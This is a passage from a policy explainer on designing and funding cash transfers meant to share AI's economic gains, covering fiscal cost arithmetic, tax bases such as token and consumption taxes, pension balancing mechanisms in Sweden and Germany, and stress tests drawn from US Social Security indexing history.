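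The rule would also pay out in deep recessions unrelated to AI. Prime-age employment was below 78 percent from late 2008 until 2016, so payments would have lasted about eight years, and they would have been a little over a third of the full amount when employment was at 75 percent. A drafter who finds that too generous can lower the starting point, but that would leave more people without help early in displacement.

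A larger payment could also lead some people to stop working, which would lower the employment rate and raise the payment again. In the trigger-only version, each point of lost employment adds an eighth of the full amount, or $62.50 a month ($750 a year) before indexing. The Alaskan evidence suggests that an increase of that size would have little effect on work, but it comes from payments much smaller than $500 a month. The cap on activation stops the feedback once the payment reaches the full amount.

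## Keeping the payments affordable

A transfer's cost relative to the economy depends on how large the payment is compared with average output, and on how many people get it:

cost ÷ output = (payment ÷ output per person) × (recipients ÷ population)

The cost of a transfer as a share of output equals the payment as a share of output per person, multiplied by the share of the population that receives it. This is true by definition, so it holds for every rule. A payment of $500 a month is about 6.4 percent of US output per person. If it goes to all adults, who make up 79 percent of the population, it costs about 5 percent of output.

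The cost of the transfer as a share of total output equals the payment as a fraction of output per person, multiplied by the fraction of people who receive it. The index affects only the first fraction, which stays constant if the payment follows output per person. The second depends on who is eligible. If only people without work are eligible, AI can raise the cost by putting more people out of work, even though no recipient gets more money.

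Displacement also affects revenue, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits:

revenue ÷ output = labor tax rate × labor share + capital tax rate × capital share

The table shows both effects in a made-up economy that taxes labor income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent.

| | Before displacement | After displacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment relative to output per person | 15% | 15% |
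| Recipients relative to population | 20% | 30% |
| Cost relative to output | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% |
| Revenue relative to output | 29.0% | 27.5% |
| Revenue left for everything else | 26.0% | 23.0% |

Half of the 3-point loss comes from the additional recipients and half from the lower labor share. If the payment were indexed to prices, output per person would have to grow by 50 percent to bring its cost back to 3 percent of output. A payment to all adults avoids the cost of additional recipients, since people who lose their jobs already receive it, but it costs far more to begin with, and the loss of revenue is the same.

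### How much room faster growth makes

Faster growth would help the US budget considerably under current law. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate that raising annual TFP growth by half a percentage point would reduce the debt ratio by 39 points, which would leave it at about 136 percent.

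Only 2 of those points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger economy, though higher interest rates cancel part of this gain. The other 30 come from spending on everything except interest, which grows more slowly than GDP for several reasons:

- Social Security raises existing retirees' benefits only with prices.
- The projections hold Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, and only then let it respond to faster growth.
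- Fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid.
- Food assistance and veterans' benefits don't respond to growth at all.
- Spending that Congress sets each year, on things like defense and research, rises only with inflation for a decade. It falls from 6.1 percent of GDP to 4.5 percent.

Indexing a benefit to output would eliminate that benefit's share of the 30 points of savings. If Congress tied existing retirees' payments to output per person, for example, it would lose the saving from the first item but keep the others. If it tied all spending except interest to GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

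The projections don't include a new transfer, so its full cost would add to projected spending. Paying every adult $100 a month and indexing the payment to output would cost 1 percent of GDP a year. If the government borrowed that much every year for thirty years and the interest rate equaled the economy's growth rate, the debt would rise by 30 percentage points of GDP, as much as slower spending growth saves. If the payment were indexed to prices instead, the debt would rise by about 23 points, assuming a constant population and growth of 2 percent a year. Growth from AI could therefore pay for a small dividend, but not for anything close to a living income. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, equal to nearly all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

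The budget also depends on who gets the additional income. In a scenario where it all goes to the top fifth of the population, debt falls by 49 points instead of 39, because these households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for everyone. In the most disruptive scenario, productivity growth increases by twice as much, but debt again falls by only 49 points because all the gains go to owners of capital.

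Dynan and colleagues get this result by assuming a tax rate of 15 percent on capital income from AI. They start from rates of about 10 percent on new investments that just cover their cost of funding and 28 percent on existing assets and exceptional profits. Weighting the two equally gives 19 percent, which they lower to 15 to allow for evasion. If the extra income were instead a mix of wages and profits, taxed at the usual 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 points. The 45-point difference is larger than the whole gain in the first scenario. A government that expects AI's gains to go to capital should therefore review its capital taxes before setting the size of a transfer.

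### Automation and European budgets

European governments tax labor heavily and spend a lot on services that need many workers, so automation could weaken their finances even while the economy grows. Spencer Bastani of Uppsala University and three coauthors estimate the effect in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Their model has a private sector and a public-service sector that includes health care and education. In both, AI lets machines take over some tasks from people at an initial saving of 20 percent. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at the world price. Output and wages rise, but the share of income going to labor falls.

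Before interest and with everything measured relative to output, the government's budget is:

deficit = public services − labor tax rate × labor share − capital tax rate × capital share − consumption tax rate × private consumption − other net revenue

In 2023, the European Union's labor tax rate was 37.0 percent and its capital tax rate was 19.6 percent. In the main scenario, machines' share of tasks rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector, to about 59 percent, and by 2.5 points in public services, to about 25 percent. Output grows by 12 percent, and the labor share falls by about 4.5 points. Each point that moves from labor to capital costs the government 0.174 points of revenue, so the deficit rises by 0.79 points of output. The rising cost of public services brings the total increase to 0.87 points.

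This estimate assumes that public services grow by 11.3 percent because people want more of them as they get richer. If governments provided the same services as before, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points. If services grew by 7.3 percent, the deficit would stay the same. The increase in the deficit ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia, mainly because the gap between labor and capital taxes differs between countries.

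Bastani and colleagues then consider cash benefits, including pensions, which equal 17.6 percent of output. The last row of the table extends their calculation to benefits indexed to capital income, which grows by 23 percent in the scenario.

| Cash benefits follow | Change in benefit spending (points of output) | Change in deficit, including benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | −2.0 | −1.1 |
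| Wages | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Output | 0 | +0.9 |
| Capital income | +1.6 | +2.5 |

Indexing benefits to prices or wages more than covers automation's cost to the budget, but only because pensioners and other recipients fall behind. If benefits are indexed to output, the government has to find the 0.87 points elsewhere. In this model, raising the capital tax rate from 19.6 to about 21 percent would be enough, and about 24 percent would cover benefits indexed to capital income. Neither increase looks impossible, though the model leaves out the effect that taxes would have on investment.

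Bastani and colleagues also assume full employment. They note that lost jobs would reduce tax revenue and increase benefit spending, so the deficit could rise by more than they estimate. Wages could also fall in the short run. When they hold the amount of capital fixed, wages drop 9 to 10 percent because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. A wage-indexed benefit would then cost the government less, but recipients would lose nearly a tenth of their income.

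#### When foreigners own the AI

The results get worse if the new machines and software belong to people outside Europe. If foreign investors finance all the additional capital and Europe taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, whether or not public services grow with demand. Europe collects no capital tax on the foreign investors' profits, and it also loses consumption tax because they don't spend those profits in Europe. If governments tax the profits where firms use the capital, the deficit rises by only 0.8 points, or 0.2 if public services don't grow with demand.

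Affordability also depends on the reference variable. In this case, GDP grows by more than 12 percent but residents' income grows by only about 1.5 percent, nearly all of it from higher wages, so a payment tied to GDP would quickly outgrow the incomes that fund it.

Taxing the profits where they arise may be hard if they take the form of license fees. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the ordinary return on machines from the fee a country pays to the foreign owner of an AI model. In the simulation, corporate taxes, robot taxes and taxes on computing mostly miss the fee. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country reaches it, as does a withholding tax, which the payer deducts before sending the money abroad. Wossnig assumes that the fee is about an eighth of output, so the simulation is better evidence about which taxes reach the fee than about how large the fee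 is. A country that imports its AI should probably have one of these two taxes in place before it promises its residents a payment tied to GDP.

### How productive AI would have to be

Instead of starting with a forecast of AI's effects, a government could ask how productive AI would have to become to fund a given payment. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University derives such a threshold in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* The budget condition is:

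transfer ÷ output = public capture × (1 − operating costs) × capital's share of output

Public capture is the fraction of AI profits that the government obtains through taxes, public ownership or other means. Operating costs, such as computing and safety work, are a fraction of the profits before these costs. Capital's share of output grows as AI gets better at the tasks that machines can do. Solving for AI's productivity on those tasks, relative to automation before AI, gives:

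required productivity = (1 ÷ a) × [b ÷ (capture × (1 − operating costs))]^σ × (A × k)^(1 − σ)

Here, a is the share of tasks that machines can do, b is the transfer as a share of output, A is the general level of technology, k is the ratio of capital to output, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

Nayebi uses US figures where possible and assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks, that this share never grows, that AI creates no new jobs, and that capital stays in a stable proportion to output. Tasks are also assumed to be hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.66), so human work remains a bottleneck. Operating costs are assumed to take 60 percent, a rough figure based on outside estimates of OpenAI's margins. The transfer is $12,000 a year for every adult, or 11 percent of GDP. To fund it, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation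 if the government captured 14.5 percent of the profits, which is the average federal tax rate on corporate profits. Capturing a third of the profits would lower the requirement to 3.2 times.

The 5.6 figure doesn't work, however. The government would keep 0.145 × 0.40, or 5.8 percent, of capital income. Even if capital received all of the country's output, that would fund a transfer of only 5.8 percent of GDP. The formula still gives an answer because it doesn't cap capital's share of output at 100 percent. Applying the budget condition to some of the other rates Nayebi considers gives the following.

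| Public capture | Required productivity | Capital's share of output needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.5% (United States) | 5.6 | 190% |
| 22% (Norway's tax rate) | 4.2 | 125% |
| 29.7% (Japan's tax rate for large firms) | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

With these operating costs, the government would have to capture at least 27.5 percent of capital income to fund the 11 percent transfer, however much AI improved. This strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that governments can't just wait for better AI but have to improve their ability to collect the money. A transfer of 5 percent of GDP is possible at the current US rate, but it would require a productivity of 3.3, and capital would have to receive 86 percent of output.

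These results are still optimistic because the budget condition assumes that the government spends everything it captures on the transfer, although corporate taxes already pay for other things. On the other hand, operating costs may fall well below 60 percent. Nayebi also finds that a few dominant AI companies would make the transfer easier to fund because they would earn larger profits, but doesn't treat this as an argument for monopoly.

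### Paying out only what a tax raises

A law can avoid deficits by promising a tax rate instead of an amount. It names a tax and divides the revenue equally:

payment per person = tax rate × tax base ÷ number of recipients

Limiting payments to the revenue from a particular tax caps their total cost, as Alaska's limit on withdrawals from its Permanent Fund does, but doesn't guarantee anyone a particular amount. The payments automatically follow the tax base, so choosing the tax also determines which economic measure they track.

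Marinescu's small cash benefit for everyone is a payment of this kind. She calls it the digital dividend and would fund it with a tax on the digital sector. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, has proposed a dividend with the same name. According to the university's Ford School, Stevenson's version would tax data and exceptional profits and direct the money to people with low and middle incomes.

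Even a small dividend needs a large tax base. Paying 270 million American adults $100 a month would cost $324 billion a year. Wossnig lists an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tax revenue from AI models at 3 percent. Funding the dividend at that rate would require $10.8 trillion of taxable revenue, about a third of US GDP. The alternatives are a higher rate, a broader tax or a smaller payment in the early years.

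#### Taxes on AI use

Several proposals from 2026 would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and providers bill for. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favor a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge, close to the payroll tax rate that US employers pay. Weinberg would set the money aside for displaced workers and decide later how to pay it out.

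Whether the tax is a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per token matters a lot. Wossnig reports the writer Dave Friedman's objection that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year. If a provider charges $10 for a million tokens, a tax of 50 cents adds 5 percent. If the price drops to 5 cents, the same tax is ten times the price. Providers also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. A percentage tax has neither problem, but its revenue would stay small if competition made AI very cheap. Friedman also warns that a tax on domestic providers would favor foreign ones, so the law should tax the customer's purchase wherever the provider is based.

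#### Taxes on companies' value

In *How do we pay for universal basic income?*, writer and basic income advocate Santens proposes a much broader base. Every company with more than $100 million in annual revenue or market value would issue new shares worth 1.5 percent of its value each year. At current prices, each year's shares would be worth about $1.44 trillion, or a little over $4,000 for each US resident. Santens wants to pay this out instead of building a fund. The government would have to sell the shares every year to pay people in cash, so the payment would rise and fall with stock prices. Unlike an AI tax, the share levy would also reach gains that go to businesses that use AI.

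#### Taxing consumption

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. If AI reduces that revenue, a government must replace what it loses before it can fund anything new. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on consumption may become the main source of revenue. According to Dynan and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood would use these taxes to fund a basic income.

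The case for a consumption tax is that owners of capital pay it when they spend, while the return on new investment stays the same. Someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 5 percent and spend $105 next year. If the tax takes a fifth of all spending, that person can buy goods worth $80 now or $84 next year, so investing still earns 5 percent. A 20 percent tax on investment income would leave $104 next year and cut the return to 4 percent.

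Rich people save much of their income, so a consumption tax might not collect much from AI profits for years, although the payments would be due every month. Recipients would also pay the tax. If a new 10 percent tax raised consumer prices by 10 percent, $500 would buy what $455 did before. A price-indexed payment would then rise from $500 to $550, and part of the new revenue would go toward that increase.

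Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which AI systems produce most output and use a growing part of it to run and expand themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves. They compare this to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how much people value the present over the future. That stage is far from current conditions, and a drafter doesn't need to provide for it now. But a law that funds a permanent payment from one named tax should let the legislature replace that tax without reopening the payment formula.

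### Automatic balancing

A payment that depends entirely on one tax may vary too much to live on, while one that follows an index with no link to revenue can become unaffordable. Automatic balancing is a compromise in which the payment follows its index in normal years but grows more slowly when the program's income or assets fall short of its obligations. Sweden and Germany use it in their public pensions.

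#### Sweden's balance ratio

Swedish workers and employers pay a fixed contribution into the main public pension, about 16 percent of pay. Each worker has an account on paper that normally grows with average income, and pensions follow average income minus 1.6 percentage points. Every year the pension agency calculates:

balance ratio = (value of future contributions + buffer fund) ÷ pensions owed

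The agency estimates the value of future contributions by multiplying a year's contributions by the average time between paying money in and drawing it out, which is a little over 30 years. If the ratio falls below 1, the agency multiplies the index by the ratio, so pensions and workers' accounts grow more slowly or shrink. When the ratio recovers, they grow faster than average income until the index has caught up.

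The 2008 financial crisis reduced the buffer fund, and the ratio fell to about 0.967, which would have cut pensions by 4.5 percent in 2010. Parliament changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the fund's value, which raised the ratio to 0.983 and reduced the cut to 3 percent. Pensions then fell by 4.3 percent in 2011 and, after two years of increases, by 2.7 percent in 2014. The government also lowered taxes on pensioners, which made up for part of the loss. By 2018 the index had caught up and balancing ended.

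Since 2017, only a third of any shortfall affects the index each year. A ratio of 0.97 now slows growth by 1 percent instead of 3. This makes pensions steadier, but the system takes longer to get back into balance.

Pensioners bore most of the cost. Workers' accounts lost value too, but those who retired after 2018 had recovered the loss by the time they retired. Pensions returned to their former level relative to average income, but pensioners did not get back the payments they had missed, and some died before the recovery. Contribution rates didn't change. A separate minimum pension, which the state funds from general taxes, partly protected the poorest.

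A clause like Sweden's would work badly if AI displaced workers. A system with future contributions worth 88, a buffer fund of 15 and obligations of 100 has a ratio of 1.03. If a tenth of workers lose their jobs while average pay stays the same, contributions fall to 79.2 and the ratio to 0.94. Payments would then fall behind pay, although the economy might be producing more than ever. A transfer meant to share AI's gains should therefore count taxes on capital or consumption, as well as on wages, as income.

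#### Germany's sustainability factor

German pensions follow wages, with corrections for changes in contribution rates and for the number of people the system has to support. The second correction, the sustainability factor, dates from 2005:

sustainability factor = 1 − ¼ × growth in the number of pensioners per contributor

The calculation uses standardized pensioners and contributors, so someone with a very small pension or low pay counts as less than one. If the number of pensioners per 100 contributors rises 4 percent, from 50 to 52, pensions grow about 1 percentage point less than wages. When employment rises, the factor makes pensions grow faster than wages.

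Under the formula, pensions absorb only a quarter of the cost of a rising ratio. If they had to absorb the whole increase, they would grow 4 points less than wages. The rest of the cost falls on workers and employers, who pay higher contributions, and on the federal budget.

German law also limits how much the factor can hold pensions down. Pensions can't fall in euros, although the government can recover a skipped cut by holding back later increases. Since 2019 the standard pension, for someone with 45 years of average earnings, has also had a floor of 48 percent of average earnings. The floor was due to expire in 2025, but in December of that year parliament extended it to 2031. When the factor would push pensions below the floor, they stay at the floor and the federal government covers the difference from general taxes. Taxpayers then bear the part of the adjustment that the factor was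 meant to put on pensioners. The government expected this to cost around €11 billion in 2031.

#### Dividing a shortfall

A drafter can combine the two designs in a transfer rule that sets the division openly:

payment = indexed payment × (1 − recipients' part × shortfall)

The shortfall is the percentage by which the program's revenue falls below the cost of the full indexed payment. If the full payment costs 5 percent of GDP but the taxes that fund it raise only 4.5 percent of GDP, the shortfall is 10 percent.

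| Recipients' part | Monthly payment | Additional taxes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | $450 | None |
| Half | $475 | 0.25% of GDP |
| A quarter, as in Germany's factor | $487.50 | 0.375% of GDP |
| None | $500 | 0.5% of GDP |

The right division depends on recipients' other income. A $50 cut is tolerable for someone with a salary but serious for someone who has lost their job to AI. The law could protect a minimum payment indexed to prices and cut only the amount above it, but this would save less money.

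The taxpayers' part can come from taxes on wages or profits. If the labor share has fallen to 40 percent of GDP, raising 0.5 percent of GDP from wages takes an additional 1.25 percentage points of tax on labor income. Raising the same amount from profits takes about 0.83 points on capital income, provided that the owners don't move the profits abroad.

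## Testing the rule against productivity surges, slumps and bad data

A formula can be affordable on average and still produce payments in particular years that a government won't accept. Sweden's parliament changed its balancing clause the first time the clause would have cut pensions. Drafters can run a rule through several made-up economies to find many such problems before it becomes law.

### How to run the test

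A spreadsheet is enough for most rules. The steps are:

1. Write out the formula exactly, including the dates, the rounding and the treatment of revised figures.
2. Decide which results would be unacceptable, such as a cut of more than 3 percent in one year.
3. Choose paths for output, prices, wages, employment and the value of any fund.
4. Calculate the payment for every year of each path, and continue until all lags and averages have worked through.
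5. Record the payment, its share of output, and its largest one-year rise and fall.

If the payment depends on when someone was born or first claimed, the drafter has to repeat the last two steps for each group.

The choice of paths matters most, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund has a good method for choosing them. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* first applies past crises to the fund's current investments. A repeat of the 2008–09 crash would reduce the fund's value by 29.8 percent. Because the next crisis may be different, the managers also invent scenarios, which they select for likelihood and severity and update every year. In one scenario, spending on AI fails to raise productivity and share prices collapse.

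### Four rules on three paths

The test below covers seven years. Output per person starts at 100 and every payment starts at 10. The paths are:

- **Lasting surge:** output per person grows by 6 percent a year for all seven years.
- **Boom and slump:** it grows by 6 percent a year for five years, then falls by 4 percent a year for two.
- **False spike:** it grows by 2 percent a year, but the statistical agency first reports 6 percent for the third year and corrects this a year later.

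In these tests, prices and population stay constant. The wage rule follows total wages per resident. The labor share starts at 60 percent, falls by 2 percentage points in each year of 6 percent growth and otherwise doesn't change. The output-share rule pays 10 percent of output, using the latest figures, and doesn't reclaim overpayments. The fund has been worth 200 per person for several years and pays 5 percent of its average value over the last five year-ends. After payouts, it grows by 10 percent in each year of the surge or boom and by 2 percent a year in the false-spike path. In the slump, it loses 40 percent in the first year and stays level in the second. The only lag comes from the fund's averaging.

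| Path | Payment follows | Payment in year 7 | Percent of output | Largest one-year rise | Largest one-year fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting surge | Prices | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wages | 11.5 | 7.7 | 2.5% | 0 |
| | Output share | 15.0 | 10.0 | 6.0% | 0 |
| | Fund payout | 16.3 | 10.8 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Boom and slump | Prices | 10.0 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wages | 10.3 | 8.3 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
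| | Output share | 12.3 | 10.0 | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| | Fund payout | 12.7 | 10.3 | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| False spike | Prices | 10.0 | 8.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wages | 11.5 | 10.0 | 2.0% | 0 |
| | Output share | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| | Fund payout | 11.0 | 9.6 | 2.0% | 0 |

The wage rule does worst in the boom and slump. Recipients get only part of the boom, because the labor share is falling, but they bear the whole slump. After seven years, output is up 23 percent and their payment is up 3 percent.

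Only the output-share rule reacts to the false spike, but that is because the test puts the error in the output figures. Wage data can be just as misleading, as British earnings growth was in 2021, so a drafter should repeat the third path with an error in each index. A jump that statisticians never revise away, like the one in Ireland's GDP in 2015, is also worth testing.

### A fund after a crash

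The fund looks safest in the boom and slump because its payment is the highest and falls less than wages or output. This is partly because the test stops too early. If the fund stayed at its new value for three more years, the payment would drop from 12.7 to 9.7, falling almost 12 percent in the last of those years.

The problem is clearer in a faster boom. Suppose a fund grows by 20 percent a year, from 100 at the first year-end to 207 at the fifth, and then loses 40 percent.

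| | Before the crash | After the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last five year-end values | 100, 120, 144, 173, 207 | 120, 144, 173, 207, 124 |
| Average | 148.8 | 153.7 |
| Payout at 5 percent | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Payout as a percentage of the latest value | 3.6 | 6.2 |

The payout rises after the crash because 124 replaces 100 in the average. The fund then has to earn more than 6 percent a year to stay at 124. If it does, the payout rises slightly once more and then falls to 6.2 over the following three years.

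A loss of 40 percent is plausible. In its scenario of an AI collapse, Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that Norway's fund would lose 35 percent. The fund's shares would lose 53 percent, but just over a quarter of the fund is in bonds, which would gain 10 percent. A fund that owned only AI companies would have no bonds to offset its losses.

The law can also limit the payout to a percentage of the fund's latest value. With a limit of 5.5 percent, the payout in the example would drop from 7.4 to 6.8 immediately after the crash. The limit protects the fund but gives recipients less time to adjust.

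### The US formula of 1972

Prices are constant in these paths, so the table could not have revealed the mistake the US Congress made when it first indexed Social Security in 1972.

Before 1972, Congress passed a law each time it raised Social Security benefits. The benefit formula paid a percentage of a worker's average monthly wage, with a higher percentage on the first part. Congress could increase benefits by raising these percentages, which helped current and future retirees equally (Huston, Davies and Breslauer 2021, *Social Security*). The 1972 law made this automatic by raising the percentages in line with consumer prices.

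Raising the formula's percentage in line with prices was correct for people who had already retired. But for people still working, it counted inflation twice, because wages also tend to rise with prices. Suppose the formula pays 40 percent of an average monthly wage of $500, or $200 a month, and then prices and wages both double. A retiree's payment doubles to $400, which buys the same amount as before. A worker who spends a whole career at the new wages averages $1,000 a month, and the percentage is now 80, so the benefit is $800, twice the retiree's.

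Something partly offset the error. The formula paid lower percentages on higher wages, and Congress didn't raise the brackets as wages grew. More and more of each worker's wages therefore counted at the lower percentages. A rough version of the result is:

growth in new benefits ≈ price growth + 0.45 × wage growth

The 0.45 is only illustrative. The official projections in 1972 assumed that prices would rise by 2.75 percent a year and wages by 5 percent. Under those assumptions, new benefits grow by 2.75 + 0.45 × 5 = 5 percent, the same rate as wages, and the formula looks sound. If prices rise by 8.7 percent and wages by 8 percent, new benefits grow by 12.3 percent, so they rise about 4 percent a year relative to wages.

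#### Why nobody stopped it

Social Security's actuaries had seen signs of the problem two years earlier. *It's Fine to Embrace FDR's Vision of Social Security*, by the policy analyst Andrew Biggs in Little Known Facts, describes a test they ran in September 1970. They raised assumed inflation from 2 to 3 percent a year, left real wage growth unchanged, and found that the average cost of benefits from 1975 to 2040 rose by 21 percent. Inflation should hardly change the relative cost of a properly indexed formula, because it raises benefits and the wages that fund them by about the same percentage, so the result should have led someone to check the formula.

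The law also passed quickly. Kelley and Humphreys recount in *Congressional Intent Concerning the 'Notch' Issue* that Senator Frank Church proposed the indexing on June 28, 1972, as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit. Both houses passed it two days later, and President Nixon signed it the day after that. The committees that normally examined such changes never considered the amendment's 20 percent benefit increase or the new method for projecting costs.

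Biggs suspects that senior officials understood the risk and kept quiet because they wanted higher benefits. He infers this from what he could not find in the congressional record, and he favors a smaller program himself. His calculations are stronger evidence. If prices and wages had kept growing as they did from 1963 to 1972, low earners' benefits would have risen from 57 percent of career earnings in 1975 to 83 percent in 2045. A test using the previous decade's averages would have revealed the flaw without anyone predicting the inflation that followed.

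#### Failure and repair

Inflation was 6.2 percent in 1973 and nearly twice that in 1974. In May 1974 Social Security's trustees reported that balancing the program over 75 years would take a 27 percent increase in tax rates. The Senate asked a panel led by William Hsiao for a second opinion. The panel put the increase at 55 percent and attributed about half of the problem to the formula, which it found "responds irrationally to changes in the rate of inflation."

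From 1973 to 1982, prices rose an average of 8.7 percent a year and real wages fell. A middle earner's benefit rose from 29 percent of career earnings around 1970 to 51 percent by 1980, according to Conversable Economist's *When Social Security Went Haywire in the 1970s* (2026). Part of that rise was deliberate, because Congress had also voted for several large increases.

In 1977 Congress replaced the formula with the current one, in which prices affect only the increases after age 62. Hsiao's second panel had recommended indexing past earnings to prices instead of wages, which would have cost less in the long run, but Congress wanted new benefits to keep up with wages. The middle earner's benefit fell to about 40 percent by the mid-1980s, still well above its 1970 level.

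The repair led to years of complaints about a gap in benefits known as the "notch." People born before 1917 kept the old formula and could go on increasing their benefits by working after 1978, while people born in 1917 or soon after often received noticeably less for similar careers. Kelley and Humphreys found no evidence that Congress had compared the two groups before voting. Congress had included a transition guarantee for people turning 62 in the first five years, but the guarantee excluded later earnings and some inflation adjustments, so it often helped them little.

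To catch all these problems, a test needs to include high inflation with weak wages and report results separately for current recipients, future recipients and people on either side of the changeover date. It should also vary inflation while holding real wages constant. If that changes the payment's long-run purchasing power, the formula probably contains an error.

### The wage index scare of 2020

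The 1977 formula adjusts each person's past earnings to the average wage in the year that person turns 60, and its brackets use the same figure. If the average wage falls in a given year, everyone who turns 60 that year gets a lower benefit for life.

Social Security's index is total wages divided by the number of people who earned any wages during the year. Someone who loses a job in April still counts as one worker but has only a few months of pay, so the index tends to weaken in a recession. Other measures can rise. *Social Security's Average Wage Index Likely to Decline in 2020* (Munnell 2020) points out that average weekly earnings rose in the spring of 2020 because lower-paid workers were losing their jobs.

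In July 2020 the program's chief actuary gave Congress an illustrative scenario. Goss (2020), in *Hearing on the Effects of COVID-19 on Social Security*, assumed that total wages would be 10 percent below the forecast made before the pandemic, and the number of workers 1 percent below:

0.90 ÷ 0.99 = 0.909, so the average wage is 9.1 percent below forecast

The index would fall by 5.9 percent instead of rising by 3.5 percent as expected. Benefits would be permanently 9.1 percent lower than expected for more than 4 million people who became eligible in 2022. For a retiree with average earnings, the basic benefit would be $1,881 a month instead of $2,070. A similar worker who became eligible a year earlier would have started on about $2,000.

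Something like this had already happened on a small scale. The index fell by 1.5 percent in 2009, and people born in 1949 started with benefits 1.5 percent lower than those of similar workers a year older. Congress knew but did nothing, mainly because the loss was small.

In 2020 members of Congress proposed two remedies, neither of which passed. Senators Kaine and Cassidy's bill would have kept the index from ever dropping below its previous peak. Goss estimated that this would cost $49 billion in present value over 75 years if the scenario came true. Representative Larson's bill would also have let younger workers keep a small gain from the lower index, which would have made their 2020 earnings count for slightly more. That part of the bill would have cost $90 billion.

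The index rose by 2.83 percent in 2020, although forecasters had expected it to fall. In September 2020 the Congressional Budget Office forecast a drop of 3.8 percent, and in November Social Security's actuaries forecast a drop of 4.0 percent. By January 2021 the budget office expected a drop of only 0.5 percent, and by July almost no change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2021). The Social Security Administration published the actual figure that October. The index rose because total wages grew by 1.8 percent while the number of workers fell by 1 percent. In 2021 the index rose by 8.89 percent.

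The Private Enterprise Research Center's *Good News for Workers Born in 1960* (2021) calculates how the earlier forecasts would have affected a worker with average earnings. A drop of 3.8 percent would have lowered the benefit by $135 a month, or about $24,000 over a typical retirement. Workers born in 1960 avoided this loss because the economy recovered quickly, not because the formula protected them.

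A three-year average would have helped. Even with Goss's 5.9 percent fall, the index's average for 2018 to 2020 would have been 0.4 percent higher than for 2017 to 2019. Huston and colleagues mention a multiyear average as a permanent fix, though several bad years in a row could still pull it down. A simpler lesson for a new transfer is not to lock in anyone's payment based on a single year's index. If everyone gets the same amount and the law recalculates it annually, a bad figure does no lasting harm.

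### Smoothing, lags, caps and floors

Drafters can make a payment steadier in several ways, each with its own drawback. The next table shows how the output-share rule performs on the same paths when one feature is added at a time. Output is assumed to grow by 2 percent a year after the slump so that delayed effects show up.

| Feature | Lasting surge: payment in year 7 | Boom and slump: payment in year 7 | Boom and slump: largest one-year fall | False spike: total overpaid |
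| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0 | 12.3 | 4.0% | 0.42 |
| Three-year average | 14.2 | 12.9 | 2.1% | 0.14 |
| One-year lag | 14.2 | 12.8 | 4.0% | 0 |
| Rises limited to 3% a year, with carry-over | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| No cuts, with carry-over | 15.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0.62 |

Smoothing reduces the error from the false spike by two thirds, because the wrong figure is only one of the three averaged. It also halves the largest cut. But it makes payments lag behind a growing economy. At 6 percent growth, recipients get 5.6 percent less than under the unsmoothed rule, and at 15 percent growth they would get 12.5 percent less.

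A lag costs recipients about as much during a surge as a three-year average does. It removes the false spike completely if the correction arrives in time, but it only postpones the effects of a slump. The payment rises by 6 percent in the first year of the slump, when government revenue is falling, and is still being cut in the first year of the recovery.

A **cap with carry-over** limits each year's increase but keeps track of what the formula would have paid, so the payment can keep rising until it reaches that amount. This works very well in the boom and slump, where the payment rises by 3 percent every year, including both years of the slump, and ends at almost exactly 10 percent of output. Without carry-over, the slump would cut a payment that had never risen by the full amount of the boom, and the payment would end at 10.7 percent of output.

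If the surge lasts, the cap leaves recipients with 18 percent less than the formula amount after seven years. If output growth then slowed to 2 percent a year, the payment would take about 21 more years to catch up. A better cap would be looser, perhaps 5 percent, or would rise when the gap became large.

A **floor** prevents cuts to the payment. With carry-over, the payment stays at its peak until output has passed its old level. In the example, holding it there lasts until the fifth year after the slump and costs the government about 2.6 percent of one year's output in total. Without carry-over, the floor would become a ratchet, because the payment would start growing from its peak as soon as output grew again and would stay 8.5 percent above the formula amount permanently. A floor also makes the false spike more expensive, because the government can't lower the payment when the data are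 corrected.

Social Security's price adjustment for existing retirees has this kind of floor. Retirees had gone two years without an increase when the program's price index rose by 4.2 percent in 2011. They got only 3.6 percent because the index was still below its 2008 peak in 2010.

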